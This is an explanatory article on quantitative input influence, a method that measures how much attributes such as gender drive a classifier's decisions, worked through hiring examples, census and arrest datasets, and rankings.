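# Quantitative input influence: measuring how much an attribute drives a classifier's decisions

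## What the method measures and what it needs

Quantitative input influence (QII) is a family of measures of how much a classifier uses each of its inputs. A classifier is a rule that assigns a record of facts about a person or thing to a category, such as "hire" or "reject". Many classifiers are programs that learned their rule from past data. Each fact in the record, such as age, gender or income, is an attribute, also called an input or a feature. To measure an attribute's influence, an analyst replaces its values with random ones, leaves the rest of each record alone, runs the classifier again and measures how much a chosen statistic about its decisions changes. Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick, then at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced the method in 2016 in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. They wanted to help people learn why a program had denied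 them a loan or flagged them for a police visit, and to give companies and regulators a test for discrimination.

Their first example is a moving company that uses a classifier to help choose its workers. The classifier receives each applicant's age, gender, weight-lifting ability, marital status and education. The male applicants are generally better at lifting, and the classifier approves men more often. This correlation between gender and hiring could arise whether the classifier relies on lifting ability or on gender itself. The difference matters legally because an American employer whose selection method disadvantages women can sometimes defend it as a business necessity. Datta, Sen and Zick point out that this defence could apply if the classifier relies on lifting ability.

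### Two hiring rules

A constructed example reduces the case to two attributes, gender and the ability to lift the required weight. There are 100 applicants, half of them women. Rule 1 hires everyone who can lift the weight. Rule 2 hires only the men who can lift it.

| | Applicants | Hired under rule 1 | Hired under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who can lift | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Women who cannot lift | 40 | 0 | 0 |
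| Men who can lift | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Men who cannot lift | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Outcome rate, women** | 50 | 20% | 0% |
| **Outcome rate, men** | 50 | 60% | 60% |

The outcome rate is the share of a population or group that the classifier gives the positive decision, here a job. Under rule 1, the men's rate is three times the women's, although the rule does not use gender. Rule 2 does use gender, and the gap is wider, but an analyst who saw only one rule's pair of rates could not tell whether that rule used gender. For example, a lottery that picked 10 of the 50 women and 30 of the 50 men, regardless of strength, would have the same outcome rates as rule 1 while using only gender.

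Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook chapter *Classification* treats a population as a fixed table in which each combination of attribute values has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. These weights are the joint distribution. For the 100 applicants they are 0.10, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, in the order of the table. The marginal distribution of one attribute disregards all the others. To find the weight of a value, one adds the joint weights of every combination that contains it, so 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 of the applicants can lift, and 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 are women. If gender and lifting ability were independent, each joint weight would be the product of two marginal weights, and women who can lift would make up 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 of the applicants. They make up only 0.10, and this shortfall is the association between the two attributes. Because of it, a rule based on lifting ability also produces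 different results for women and men.

### Observing an attribute and intervening on it

Observing an attribute means selecting the records that have a certain value and seeing what happens to them. Among the 100 applicants, 20% of the women can lift, compared with 40% of all applicants, so any difference in hiring may come from gender or from lifting ability. *Classification* describes this as an inherent limit of every criterion based only on observed distributions. The same difference in acceptance rates can come from a decision-maker who penalizes people for their group membership, or from a social inequality that gives one group an advantage before anyone applies.

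An intervention changes the attribute's value and leaves the other inputs as they are. For example, it could change the gender field to "man" in the record of one of the ten women who can lift. Rule 1 hires her before and after the change. Rule 2 hires her only after it. Since nothing else in the record has changed, the gender field must be the reason.

In QII, the analyst does this to every record in the population, drawing the new value at random from the attribute's marginal distribution without regard to the record's other attributes. *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018), a paper that builds on QII, gives the probability of a record after the intervention as the probability of its other attributes multiplied by the marginal probability of the new value. Among the 100 applicants, the expected share of records that combine "woman" with "can lift" rises from 10% to 20%, the share there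 would be if the two attributes were independent. The replacement removes the association between gender and ability to lift but, on average, leaves the overall proportions of women and of people who can lift unchanged. The influence of gender is the difference the replacement makes to a quantity the analyst chooses, such as the share of women hired.

With so few attributes, an analyst could detect the use of gender under rule 2 without this method, by comparing the men who can lift with the women who can lift. That comparison breaks down when attributes move closely together. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the extreme case, in which an algorithm has two inputs, each 0 or 1, that always agree in the data, and its output is the first input. In the data, the output is 1 whenever the second input is 1. Yet if one sets the second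 input to 1 and lets the first vary as it normally does, the output is 1 half of the time, as it was before. Similarly, suppose that every man could lift and no woman could. A rule that hired the strong and a rule that hired men would then agree about every real applicant, and only a made-up record, such as one of a woman who can lift, would separate them.

Real data are less extreme, but Datta, Sen and Zick found that measures of association fail on them too. They used American census records to predict whether a person has a high income, and a long-running survey of young people to predict whether a person has a history of arrests. For each dataset they trained four kinds of classifier, once with gender as an input and once without. Removing gender hardly changed its correlation with the decisions. For the income classifier built with logistic regression, a standard linear method, the correlation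 went from 0.218 to 0.215, and for one of the arrest classifiers it rose from 0.247 to 0.260. A measure of the disparity between men and women went up in four of the eight comparisons and down in the other four. These measures therefore could not reliably show whether a classifier had received gender. The influence of gender, here the average chance that randomly replacing a person's gender changes the decision, lay between 0.012 and 0.149 for the classifiers that received gender. It was necessarily zero for the rest, because a program that never receives gender cannot respond to it.

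The intervention isolates direct use of a feature. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017), which applies QII to film recommendations, says that breaking the correlations focuses the measurement on explicit use of a feature rather than use through correlated features. Rule 1 makes no explicit use of gender, yet women still do much worse under it than men. No measurement of the gender field can settle whether a lifting requirement is acceptable.

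Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true features from the values entered into the program, and their causal claim concerns only the entered values. Changing "woman" to "man" in a record shows how the program responds to that field, but not how the applicant's life, training or strength would have differed had she been a man. This restriction makes the analyst's task easier, because it requires no theory of how gender, education and strength affect one another in the world, only the fact that the program's inputs determine its output.

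### Access to the classifier and data

The method first requires black-box access. Datta, Sen and Zick take this term from software testing, where it means the tester controls every input and sees every output. The company that runs a classifier has this access, and a regulator or auditor may obtain it. Outsiders who study a web service through its public pages usually lack it because they can set only some of the inputs and see only some of the outputs.

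The method also needs a dataset of real inputs. An analyst almost never knows the true distribution of the people a classifier will judge, and so estimates it from records. The classifier runs on these records, which also supply the replacement values. To compare groups, the analyst must also know which group each person belongs to, even if the classifier never receives that information.

The procedure consists only of running the classifier on inputs and tallying its outputs, so it does not require access to the model's internals and works equally for a two-line rule, a decision tree or a large learned model. The analyst also does not need the true outcomes that the classifier is meant to predict. This is very useful in hiring, where a firm rarely finds out how the people it rejected would have done the job. However, because the method does not use true outcomes, influence does not measure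 whether the decisions were good.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit that needs only two queries to the deployed scoring program per decision. The first uses the real record, and the second uses the record after neutralising the proxies, the attributes through which a protected one such as gender can affect the score. If the outcome changes, the audit flags the decision. The audit needs the same kind of access as QII but replaces the original values with different ones. It can detect only the influence of proxies that someone has listed.

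Access to the classifier is nevertheless the requirement most likely to cause trouble. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (2024) predicts that auditors will have less of it as companies deploy more proprietary models. It proposes making assumptions about how the model behaves and settling for upper and lower bounds where direct queries are impossible. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, object that the method requires classifying records that may make no sense. In medical data on men and women, for example, random replacement could create a record of a pregnant man. They developed a measure that uses only the labelled dataset, without queries, and they accept that this limits what it can do.

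### Earlier measures

The replacement step predates QII, and Leo Breiman described a version of it in 2001 in *Random Forests*, a paper on classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees. For each tree, he took the examples it had not trained on, shuffled the values of one variable among them and ran them through the tree. He then compared the forest's votes with the true labels to see how much the error rate rose. This rise is now called permutation importance. In one test, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues, and shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error rate.

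Shuffling a column is much the same as drawing each value independently from its marginal distribution, as Datta, Sen and Zick acknowledge. But permutation importance measures lost accuracy, which requires the true labels, while QII measures changed decisions. Suppose that shuffling gender reverses ten hiring decisions, five from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, so the permutation importance of gender is zero, although ten people have received a different decision. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) extended Breiman's permutation importance to any prediction model by dividing the model's error after scrambling by its error before. A ratio of 1 is taken to mean no reliance on the variable, but it shows only that the error has not changed, so this measure would also miss the ten reversed decisions.

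Anupam Datta and Zick published their first influence measure in 2015, with Amit Datta and Ariel Procaccia, in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*. It compares each profile in a dataset with others that differ in only one attribute, and counts how often the classification differs too. They tried it on Google's advertising system, using 1,200 simulated browsers that covered every combination of two genders, three age bands and two languages. The highest influence they found for any single advertisement was that of language on an advertisement in Spanish, which Google had shown only to browsers set to Spanish. This result was expected, but it was reassuring as a check on the measure.

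The experiment worked partly because the researchers built the dataset themselves and could include every combination. An ordinary dataset may contain no two profiles that differ in just one attribute, according to the 2015 paper, and Sliwinski and colleagues report that the measure can show zero influence on real data for this reason. By default, the measure also gives every profile equal weight, however many people share it, so in the hiring example the 40 women who cannot lift would together count for no more than the 10 who can. A weighted variant in the 2015 paper corrects this for the original profiles but not for the replacement values. The measure also changes only one attribute at a time, so it misses cases where a decision would change only if two attributes changed together.

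QII replaced it a year later. The analyst now creates the altered record instead of searching the dataset for a matching pair, and runs the classifier on it, so the method now requires black-box access. The analyst draws replacement values from the distribution of the data, and can replace several attributes at once and divide their joint effect among them with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. The 2016 paper also lets the analyst choose which outcome to track, from one person's decision to the difference between two groups. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that assign credit to inputs, consider QII important because it separates the question about influence from the technique for estimating the answer. Two analysts can correctly measure the influence of gender on the same classifier and get different figures if they drew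 the new values from different distributions or tracked different outcomes.

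## Measuring the influence of one attribute

Datta and colleagues define the influence of an attribute *i* as the difference between two values of the same statistic, before and after the random replacement:

influence of *i* = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

Here X is a record drawn at random from the population. U is another record, drawn independently from the same population, and Uᵢ is its value for attribute *i*. X₋ᵢUᵢ is X with its value for attribute *i* replaced by Uᵢ. Q is the quantity of interest, a number that summarises the classifier's decisions on the records it receives, such as the share of women it hires.

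Suppose *i* is lifting ability, X is a woman who cannot lift, and U is a man who can. Then X₋ᵢUᵢ is a woman who can lift. The man's gender has no effect because the analyst copies only his entry for lifting ability. U is drawn independently of X, so 40% of draws give "can lift", whoever X is.

For the women's hiring rate, the definition becomes a difference between two probabilities, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

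influence of *i* = P(classifier hires X | X is a woman) − P(classifier hires X₋ᵢUᵢ | X is a woman)

### Women's hiring under rule 1

On the real records, rule 1 hires ten of the 50 women, or 20%. Replacing gender changes some of their records from "woman" to "man", but rule 1 does not use that entry, so it hires the same ten women. The influence of gender on women's hiring is 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.

Replacing lifting ability gives each woman a value drawn from all 100 applicants, 40 of whom can lift. On average, rule 1 then hires 20 of the 50 women, or 40%. The influence of lifting ability is 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20. Datta and colleagues describe the same pattern in their moving company example, where the classifier approves 20% of the women. Randomizing gender changes nothing, while randomizing lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20%.

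The minus sign means that the attribute's real values lower the quantity. Women's hiring rate is 20 percentage points lower with their actual lifting abilities than with abilities drawn from the whole pool. For men, the same replacement lowers the hiring rate from 60% to 40%, so the influence is +0.20. For all applicants together, the two changes cancel, so lifting ability has zero influence on the overall hiring rate even though rule 1 uses nothing else. An attribute can therefore have zero influence on one quantity even when the classifier uses it.

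To rank attributes by importance, an analyst compares the sizes of their influences and ignores the signs. The meaning of the sign is worth checking in published results. When Datta and colleagues discuss the gap between groups in their results, they describe inputs with negative influence as ones whose randomisation would shrink the gap, but under their definition a negative value means that randomisation would widen it.

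### Who counts as a woman after the replacement

In both terms of the formula, the condition "X is a woman" refers to the original record, so a woman whose gender entry has been changed to "man" still counts towards the women's hiring rate. Applying the condition to the altered record instead reverses the findings for the two hiring rules.

Rule 2, which requires both strength and the entry "man", hires no women on the real records. When the analyst randomises gender, each of the ten women who can lift has an even chance of receiving the entry "man" and being hired. On average, rule 2 then hires five of the 50 women, so the influence of gender is 0 − 0.10 = −0.10.

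Suppose the analyst instead calculated the women's rate from the altered gender column. Rule 2 never hires anyone recorded as a woman, so the rate would stay at zero and gender would appear to have no influence. Under rule 1, the applicants recorded as women after the replacement would be a random half of all applicants, and 40% of them could lift. The rate would appear to rise from 20% to 40%, so gender would appear to have an influence of −0.20, even though rule 1 does not use it.

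### The procedure

The definition refers to random draws from a population. With a dataset of *n* records, the simplest way to carry it out is to shuffle a column:

1. Run the classifier on every original record and compute the quantity of interest.
2. Copy the dataset and shuffle the column for attribute *i* across all the records, leaving every other column alone.
3. Run the classifier on each altered record.
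4. Compute the same quantity from the new decisions, using the original records to determine who belongs to which group.
5. Subtract the result of step 4 from the result of step 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with fresh shuffles and average the differences.

*Permutation feature importance*, a guide for the software library scikit-learn, describes an algorithm that uses the same repeated shuffles but tracks a score such as accuracy.

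The shuffle in step 2 must cover the whole dataset, even if the analyst cares only about women. If she shuffled lifting ability only among the women, ten of the 50 would still be able to lift. Rule 1 would hire ten women after every shuffle, and lifting ability would appear to have no influence on women's hiring.

The same error can arise unnoticed in large systems that process records in batches. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Pinterest uses to find dispensable inputs in its recommendation models. The software shuffles values within each batch, and the average over such shuffles need not equal the average over shuffles of the whole dataset. If the table were sorted by gender, for example, most batches would contain only women or only men. Production tables are usually in some order, such as the time the data arrived, so the software randomises the order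 of the rows beforehand.

### Shuffling, drawing and pairing

Shuffling is one of three ways to replace the values. An analyst can also draw a new value for each person independently from the column, so that some people's values may appear several times and others' not at all. The third way avoids randomness by pairing every person with every value in the column. Datta and colleagues write their estimate this way before they turn to sampling. Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018) describe all three methods for permutation importance in *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*. They use repeated shuffles because of the link to Breiman's method for random forests, but say that independent draws would have worked as well.

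Full pairing gives the exact answer for the dataset. The 100 applicants form 10,000 pairs, each needing one classifier call. The 50 women account for 5,000 of these pairs, and the value is "can lift" in 2,000 of them, which gives the hiring rate of 40%. But full pairing requires *n*² calls, which is more than a billion for a dataset of 32,561 people.

A shuffle needs only *n* calls, and its expected result is the same. To see why, number the people from 1 to *n* and let c(j, k) equal 1 if the classifier hires person *j* after receiving person *k*'s value for the attribute, and 0 if it does not. Full pairing gives the hiring rate

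(1/n²) × the sum of c(j, k) over all *j* and all *k*

In a random shuffle, person *j* is equally likely to receive any of the *n* values, so each has probability 1/n. The expected decision for person *j* is therefore (1/n) times the sum of c(j, k) over all *k*. Averaging this over the *n* people gives the formula above. The new values in a shuffle do depend on one another, since a value that goes to one person cannot go to anyone else. This does not matter, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not its terms are independent. For a group's rate, the argument is the same with *j* running only over the group's members. (The formula that Datta and colleagues print for a group leaves out the division by the number of replacement values, without which the result would not be a share.)

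*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* proves the result by counting. A column of *n* values has *n*! possible orders, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, and each pairing of a person with a value occurs in exactly (*n* − 1)! of them. With three people, there are six orders, and each of the nine pairings occurs in two. Averaging over all the orders therefore gives each pairing equal weight, as full pairing does.

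A single shuffle may give a result quite far from this average. The table shows how much women's hiring under rule 1 varies across shuffles when lifting ability is replaced. The standard deviation is the typical distance between one result and the average.

| Method | Calls on altered records | Expected hiring rate, women | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every person with every value | 10,000 | 40% | 0 |
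| One set of independent draws | 100 | 40% | 6.9 points |
| One shuffle | 100 | 40% | 4.9 points |
| Average of ten shuffles | 1,000 | 40% | 1.6 points |

About seven in ten shuffles would put the women's rate between 36% and 44%. An unlucky shuffle could put it at 30%, and the analyst would then report an influence of −0.10, half the true size. Independent draws vary more because they can change the total number of people who can lift, while a shuffle keeps that total at 40 and changes only how many of the "can lift" entries go to women.

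Averaging over *R* shuffles divides the variance by *R*. Arun and colleagues stress that repetition only reduces noise, because a single shuffle is correct on average. They shuffled 381 groups of inputs ten times each. With 150,000 examples, the ranking of inputs from one shuffle had a median correlation between 0.907 and 0.959 with the ranking from the other nine, depending on the prediction and the measure of accuracy. They still recommend three to five shuffles for smaller samples. Their results support the ranking but, as they acknowledge, not the accuracy of any single figure. An auditor who must report how much gender lowers women's hiring needs an accurate figure, and so has more reason to repeat the shuffle.

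The analyst can avoid noise when an attribute has few possible values. Datta and colleagues show that the probability after the replacement equals an average over the attribute's possible values, each weighted by how common it is. In the hiring example, lifting ability has two values, so the analyst can run every record once with "can lift" and once with "cannot lift", then weight the results by 0.40 and 0.60. This takes 200 calls to the classifier, half of which repeat the original records, and gives the same 40% as the 10,000 pairings. Shuffling is more useful for an attribute such as income, where almost everyone may have a different value.

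The published estimators differ slightly in whether they include the *n* cases in which a person receives their own value back. Full pairing and the average over all shuffles both include them. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* leaves them out, because including them biases the estimate when the dataset is a sample from a larger population. Each such case reproduces the original decision, so including them multiplies the estimated influence by (n − 1)/n. If the 100 applicants were a sample, the corrected influence of lifting ability on women's hiring would be −0.202 instead of −0.200. With tens of thousands of records, the correction is negligible.

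### Comparison with measures of association

Datta and colleagues trained classifiers on census and survey data, with and without gender, and compared influence with several measures of association. The income data come from the 1994 US census database. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) lists 48,842 records with 14 attributes, including age, education, occupation and marital status, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About 24% do, according to notes supplied by the data's donors at Silicon Graphics. The dataset became a popular benchmark for fairness research, although Fairlearn's *Adult Census Dataset* points to newer datasets intended to replace it.

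The arrest data come from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *NLSY97 Data Overview* describes a nationally representative sample of 8,984 people born between 1980 and 1984, interviewed every year until 2011 and every two years after that. Datta and colleagues used age, gender, race, region, drug use and smoking from the survey as inputs for the arrest classifiers. They imagined lenders using the income classifier and police using the arrest classifier, but nobody had deployed either.

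The four kinds of classifier were logistic regression, a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries between the classes, a single decision tree and a combination of many trees. The last is gradient boosted trees in the paper's text but a random forest in its table of results. The table below gives the influence of gender and two of the measures of association between gender and the decisions. Mutual information measures how much knowing a person's gender reduces uncertainty about the decision, and is zero if the two are independent. Each pair of figures shows the result for the classifier that received gender on the left and for the one that did not on the right.

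| Dataset and classifier | Mutual information | Correlation | Influence of gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 0.045 / 0.043 | 0.218 / 0.215 | 0.036 / 0 |
| Income, support vector machine | 0.046 / 0.044 | 0.220 / 0.218 | 0.044 / 0 |
| Income, decision tree | 0.043 / 0.042 | 0.213 / 0.215 | 0.023 / 0 |
| Income, many trees | 0.044 / 0.043 | 0.218 / 0.215 | 0.012 / 0 |
| Arrests, logistic regression | 0.049 / 0.050 | 0.265 / 0.253 | 0.135 / 0 |
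| Arrests, support vector machine | 0.047 / 0.053 | 0.247 / 0.260 | 0.149 / 0 |
| Arrests, decision tree | 0.054 / 0.051 | 0.262 / 0.257 | 0.116 / 0 |
| Arrests, many trees | 0.053 / 0.052 | 0.262 / 0.259 | 0.109 / 0 |

Removing gender changes mutual information by at most 0.006, and raises it in two of the eight comparisons. It changes the Jaccard index, a measure of the overlap between two sets, by at most 0.008. The classifiers' decisions remain about as closely associated with gender because their other inputs carry much of the same information.

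The zeros in the last column could be predicted without the experiment, since a classifier cannot respond to an input it never receives. A faulty measure that doubled every influence would produce the same zeros. The experiment shows the weakness of the measures of association, but it does not show that 0.036 or 0.149 is the correct value.

The figures for the classifiers that received gender are more informative because they were not fixed in advance. On the income data, the support vector machine and the combination of trees have almost the same correlation with gender, 0.220 and 0.218, but gender has nearly four times as much influence on the support vector machine.

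These influences are average chances that the decision changes, so they cannot be negative, and changes in opposite directions do not cancel. Under rule 2, for example, the decision depends on gender for the 40 applicants who can lift. A random draw changes their gender half of the time, so the average over all applicants is 0.20.

The random draw also makes the figures smaller than a reader might expect, because it often returns the value a person already had. Datta and colleagues count 21,790 men and 10,771 women in the income data, so a draw changes a man's entry about a third of the time and a woman's about two thirds of the time. Even if every decision depended on gender, the average could not exceed about 0.44. The logistic regression's 0.036 implies that switching the gender entry would change the decision for between 5% of people (if all those affected are women) and 11% (if all are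 men).

Datta and colleagues measure an attribute's influence separately within each trained classifier, rather than by comparing a classifier trained with the attribute to one trained without it. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* objects that such a comparison involves two models and does not measure how much either of them relies on the attribute. A classifier trained without gender, for instance, may give more weight to marital status and make nearly the same decisions.

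Testing whether the measured influences are right requires a model whose use of each attribute is already known. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* reports such a test with simulated film viewers, whose ratings followed preferences the researchers had set. They trained a recommendation model on the ratings, measured influence on its predictions and scored how well the results matched the true preferences, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.75 in the most favourable setting, against 0.51 for a comparison with partly randomised preferences. In the least favourable setting it was 0.22, only slightly above the comparison's 0.19. When the researchers built the preferences directly into the model instead of training it, the measured influences matched them perfectly. This suggests that some of the earlier errors arose because the trained model had not learned the viewers'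 preferences.

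## Choosing the outcome to compare

An analyst has to decide which outcome to compare before replacing any values. Gender might affect one applicant's decision, the decisions in general, the women's hiring rate, or the difference between the women's rate and the men's, and these effects can differ in size and even in direction. Datta and colleagues define a quantity of interest for each of these questions. The replacement step is the same for all of them, so one set of altered records can often be used for several. In the formulas, c(X) = 1 means the classifier gives record X the positive decision, here a job.

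### Decisions about individuals

The narrowest quantity is one person's chance of a positive decision. For a person with record *x*, the influence of attribute *i* is

P(c(X) = 1 | X = x) − P(c(X₋ᵢUᵢ) = 1 | X = x)

The first term is 1 if the classifier accepts the person and 0 if it rejects them. Suppose the person is one of the ten women who can lift. Rule 1 hires her, but with a random value for lifting ability it would hire her 40% of the time, so the influence of lifting ability on the decision about her is 1 − 0.40 = +0.60. Rule 2 rejects her because of her gender. With a random gender, it would hire her half of the time, so the influence of gender is 0 − 0.50 = −0.50. The sign shows whether her own value helped or harmed her chances, so this quantity suits an applicant who wants to know what counted against her.

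Another applicant may only want to know whether a different value would have changed the decision, whatever the decision was. The quantity of interest is then the chance of receiving the decision the person actually received. On the real record this chance is 1, so the influence is 1 minus the chance of the same decision after the replacement, or

P(c(X₋ᵢUᵢ) ≠ c(x) | X = x)

Datta and colleagues describe this as the probability that the attribute is pivotal. When there are only two possible decisions, it equals the absolute value of the previous measure, so the woman's figures are 0.60 for lifting ability under rule 1 and 0.50 for gender under rule 2. The formula also works for a classifier with three outcomes, such as "hire", "interview" and "reject", because it doesn't require choosing which outcome counts as positive.

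Averaging the pivotal probability over the whole population gives a general measure of how much the classifier uses an attribute:

the sum over all records *x* of P(X = x) × P(c(X₋ᵢUᵢ) ≠ c(x) | X = x)

Under rule 1, lifting ability is pivotal with probability 0.60 for the 40 applicants who can lift and 0.40 for the 60 who cannot, so the average is 0.48. Its influence on the overall hiring rate was zero because the jobs gained and lost cancelled out. The average counts both, so it is better for ranking attributes by how much the classifier uses them.

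Some classifiers decide partly at random. The output for each person is then a set of probabilities, one for each category, so subtracting one output from another no longer gives a single number. Datta and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between the two probability distributions instead.

### Decisions about groups

For a group Y, which can be any subset of the population, the quantity of interest is the outcome rate P(c(X) = 1 | X in Y), as in the women's hiring figures. This suits a question about how one group fares, but an attribute's influence can differ sharply between groups. Under rule 2, lifting ability has no influence on the women's hiring rate, because the rule rejects every woman regardless of strength, but its influence on the men's rate is 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20.

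An analyst who wants to know why two groups fare differently needs the group gap, the absolute difference between their outcome rates:

gap = |P(c(X) = 1 | X in Y) − P(c(X) = 1 | X not in Y)|

An attribute's influence is the gap on the real records minus the gap after the replacement. As before, people stay in their original group whatever the altered record contains.

| | Women's rate | Men's rate | Gap | Influence on the gap |
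|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1, real records | 20% | 60% | 0.40 | |
| Rule 1, gender randomised | 20% | 60% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Rule 1, lifting ability randomised | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.40 |
| Rule 2, real records | 0% | 60% | 0.60 | |
| Rule 2, gender randomised | 10% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Rule 2, lifting ability randomised | 0% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Under rule 1, the whole gap comes from lifting ability. Under rule 2, gender contributes twice as much to the gap as lifting ability does. Yet the average pivotal probability puts them in the opposite order, with 0.26 for lifting ability and 0.20 for gender. Lifting ability changes more decisions, but gender does more to separate the women's rate from the men's. An auditor who looked only at the average could conclude that gender was the less important input. (Whether the gap amounts to discrimination is a separate question, which depends on whether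 the employer can justify using the attribute.)

A narrower gap does not necessarily mean that the disadvantaged group does better. Randomising gender under rule 2 raises women's hiring rate by 10 percentage points and lowers men's by 30, so most of the change comes from hiring fewer men. The absolute value also does not show which group is ahead. If men led by 20 points before a replacement and women led by 20 points after it, the attribute would have no influence on the gap. It is therefore safer to look at the two rates as well.

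The absolute value complicates the calculation too. When the analyst randomises lifting ability under rule 1, the two groups have equal expected rates, but most individual shuffles give one group more "can lift" entries than the other, which produces an average gap of about 0.08 between their rates. Averaging the gaps from many shuffles does not remove this error, because gaps are never negative and so cannot cancel out. The analyst would report an influence of about 0.32 instead of 0.40. Averaging each group's rate over all the shuffles before taking the absolute difference avoids the problem.

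### Difference or ratio

American employment practice has usually compared groups with a ratio. Under the 80% rule, a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the unprotected group's. Datta and colleagues cite this rule but use the difference between the two rates, because the ratio is unstable when the classifier gives few people the positive decision. Suppose a firm hires two of 50 men and one of 50 women. The ratio is 0.50, below the threshold. If the firm hired one more woman, the ratio would jump to 1, while the difference would fall only from 0.02 to 0. If it instead hired no men, the ratio would be undefined.

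The difference also has a weakness. It is 0.02 when 2% of women and 4% of men get the job, and also when 58% of women and 60% of men do. Women have half the men's chance of a job in the first case and almost the same chance in the second.

The choice of outcome can also change which attributes appear to matter. Under rule 2, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0. It rises to 0.33 when the analyst randomises gender but stays at 0 when she randomises lifting ability, because the rule still hires no women. Lifting ability therefore has no influence on the ratio, although its influence on the gap is 0.20. Someone checking compliance with the 80% rule should measure influence on the ratio, provided the classifier accepts enough people for the ratio to be stable.

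The rule's official standing is now in doubt. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) applies to employers. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the commission that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. By October, the commission had sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review quotes the commission as saying that its action would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

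### Results for income and arrests

On real data too, the attributes that most influence decisions may differ from those that most influence the gap. Datta and colleagues measured both kinds of influence for their income and arrest classifiers. In the income classifier, marital status had the highest average pivotal probability, followed by occupation, relationship (a person's role in the family) and capital gains. Sex ranked ninth of 13 attributes and race ranked last. In the arrest classifier, the order was drug history, sex, smoking history, race, birth year and region.

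The paper's charts show the gap with the opposite sign from its definition, so the table gives the direction of each effect in words.

| Gap | Attribute randomised | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Income, between the sexes | Marital status | Narrows by 0.09 |
| | Sex | Narrows by 0.07 |
| | Occupation, age, weekly hours and two measures of education | Narrows by 0.02 each |
| | Capital gains, capital losses, country, type of employer and race | Almost none |
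| | Relationship | Widens by 0.09 |
| Arrests, between racial groups | Race and sex | Narrows by 0.01 each |
| | Region and birth year | Almost none |
| | Smoking history | Widens by 0.05 |
| | Drug history | Widens by 0.08 |

Datta and colleagues emphasise that marital status contributes more than sex to the income gap between the sexes. Marital status is therefore a proxy in a stronger sense than being associated with sex, because the classifier's use of it helps produce the gap. The paper does not discuss the relationship attribute, which has an equally large effect in the opposite direction. The two attributes carry overlapping information about a person's family, so their effects are hard to interpret separately.

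The racial gap widens when the analyst randomises drug history, which means that the classifier's use of drug history narrows the gap. This result is more surprising, because drug history is correlated with race and has more influence on arrest predictions than any other attribute. An attribute can narrow the gap if it offsets the effect of the other inputs. For example, the other inputs might lead the classifier to flag one group more often, while members of the other group report more drug use.

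Datta and colleagues infer from the income results that a classifier that did not use most of these inputs would be fairer. That goes beyond what they measured, because a classifier trained without those inputs might rely more on the remaining ones and produce a similar gap.

### Rankings

A classifier judges each applicant separately, so accepting one does not prevent it from accepting another. Many employers and colleges rank their applicants and take the best, so each person's result depends on the other applicants. Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2025), in *ShaRP*, extended QII to rankings and released software for the calculations.

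The software can measure an attribute's influence on three quantities of interest for a single candidate: the score, which determines the candidate's place; the rank, which is that place; and top-*k* membership, which is whether the candidate is among the best *k*. To measure influence on rank, the software replaces the candidate's real record with an altered one and finds its new position among the other candidates, whose records do not change. Since first place is the lowest number, the software reverses the sign so that a positive influence means a better position. To explain why one candidate ranks above another, a further method takes the replacement values from the other candidate instead of drawing them at random. In every case, the software uses the Shapley value to average an attribute's effect over the possible sets of other attributes replaced with it.

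Measuring influence is useful even when the scoring formula is known. A weight shows how much a score changes when an attribute changes by one point, but an attribute's influence on rank also depends on how its values vary among the candidates. Pliatsika and colleagues give an example with eight college applicants, whose score is 0.4 × grades + 0.4 × test mark + 0.2 × essay mark. The essay has the lowest weight, yet ranking the applicants by essay alone gives the same top four in the same order (with ties broken the same way). This happens because grades and test mark add up to 9 for each of the six highest-ranked applicants, contributing 3.6 points to each score, so only the essay mark separates them.

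Influence on the score can also be misleading. When the third-placed applicant's essay mark rises from 4 to 5, her score goes from 4.4 to 4.6, but she stays third because the two applicants above her already have 4.6.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in CS Rankings, which orders 189 American computer science departments by their publications in four areas. Texas A&M University is 34th. Pliatsika and colleagues found that interdisciplinary research contributed most to its score and that theory lowered it. Systems research contributed most to its rank, accounting for 20.8 of the places between the department and the middle of the list. Artificial intelligence accounted for 19.5 places, interdisciplinary research for 18.7 and theory for 2.0.

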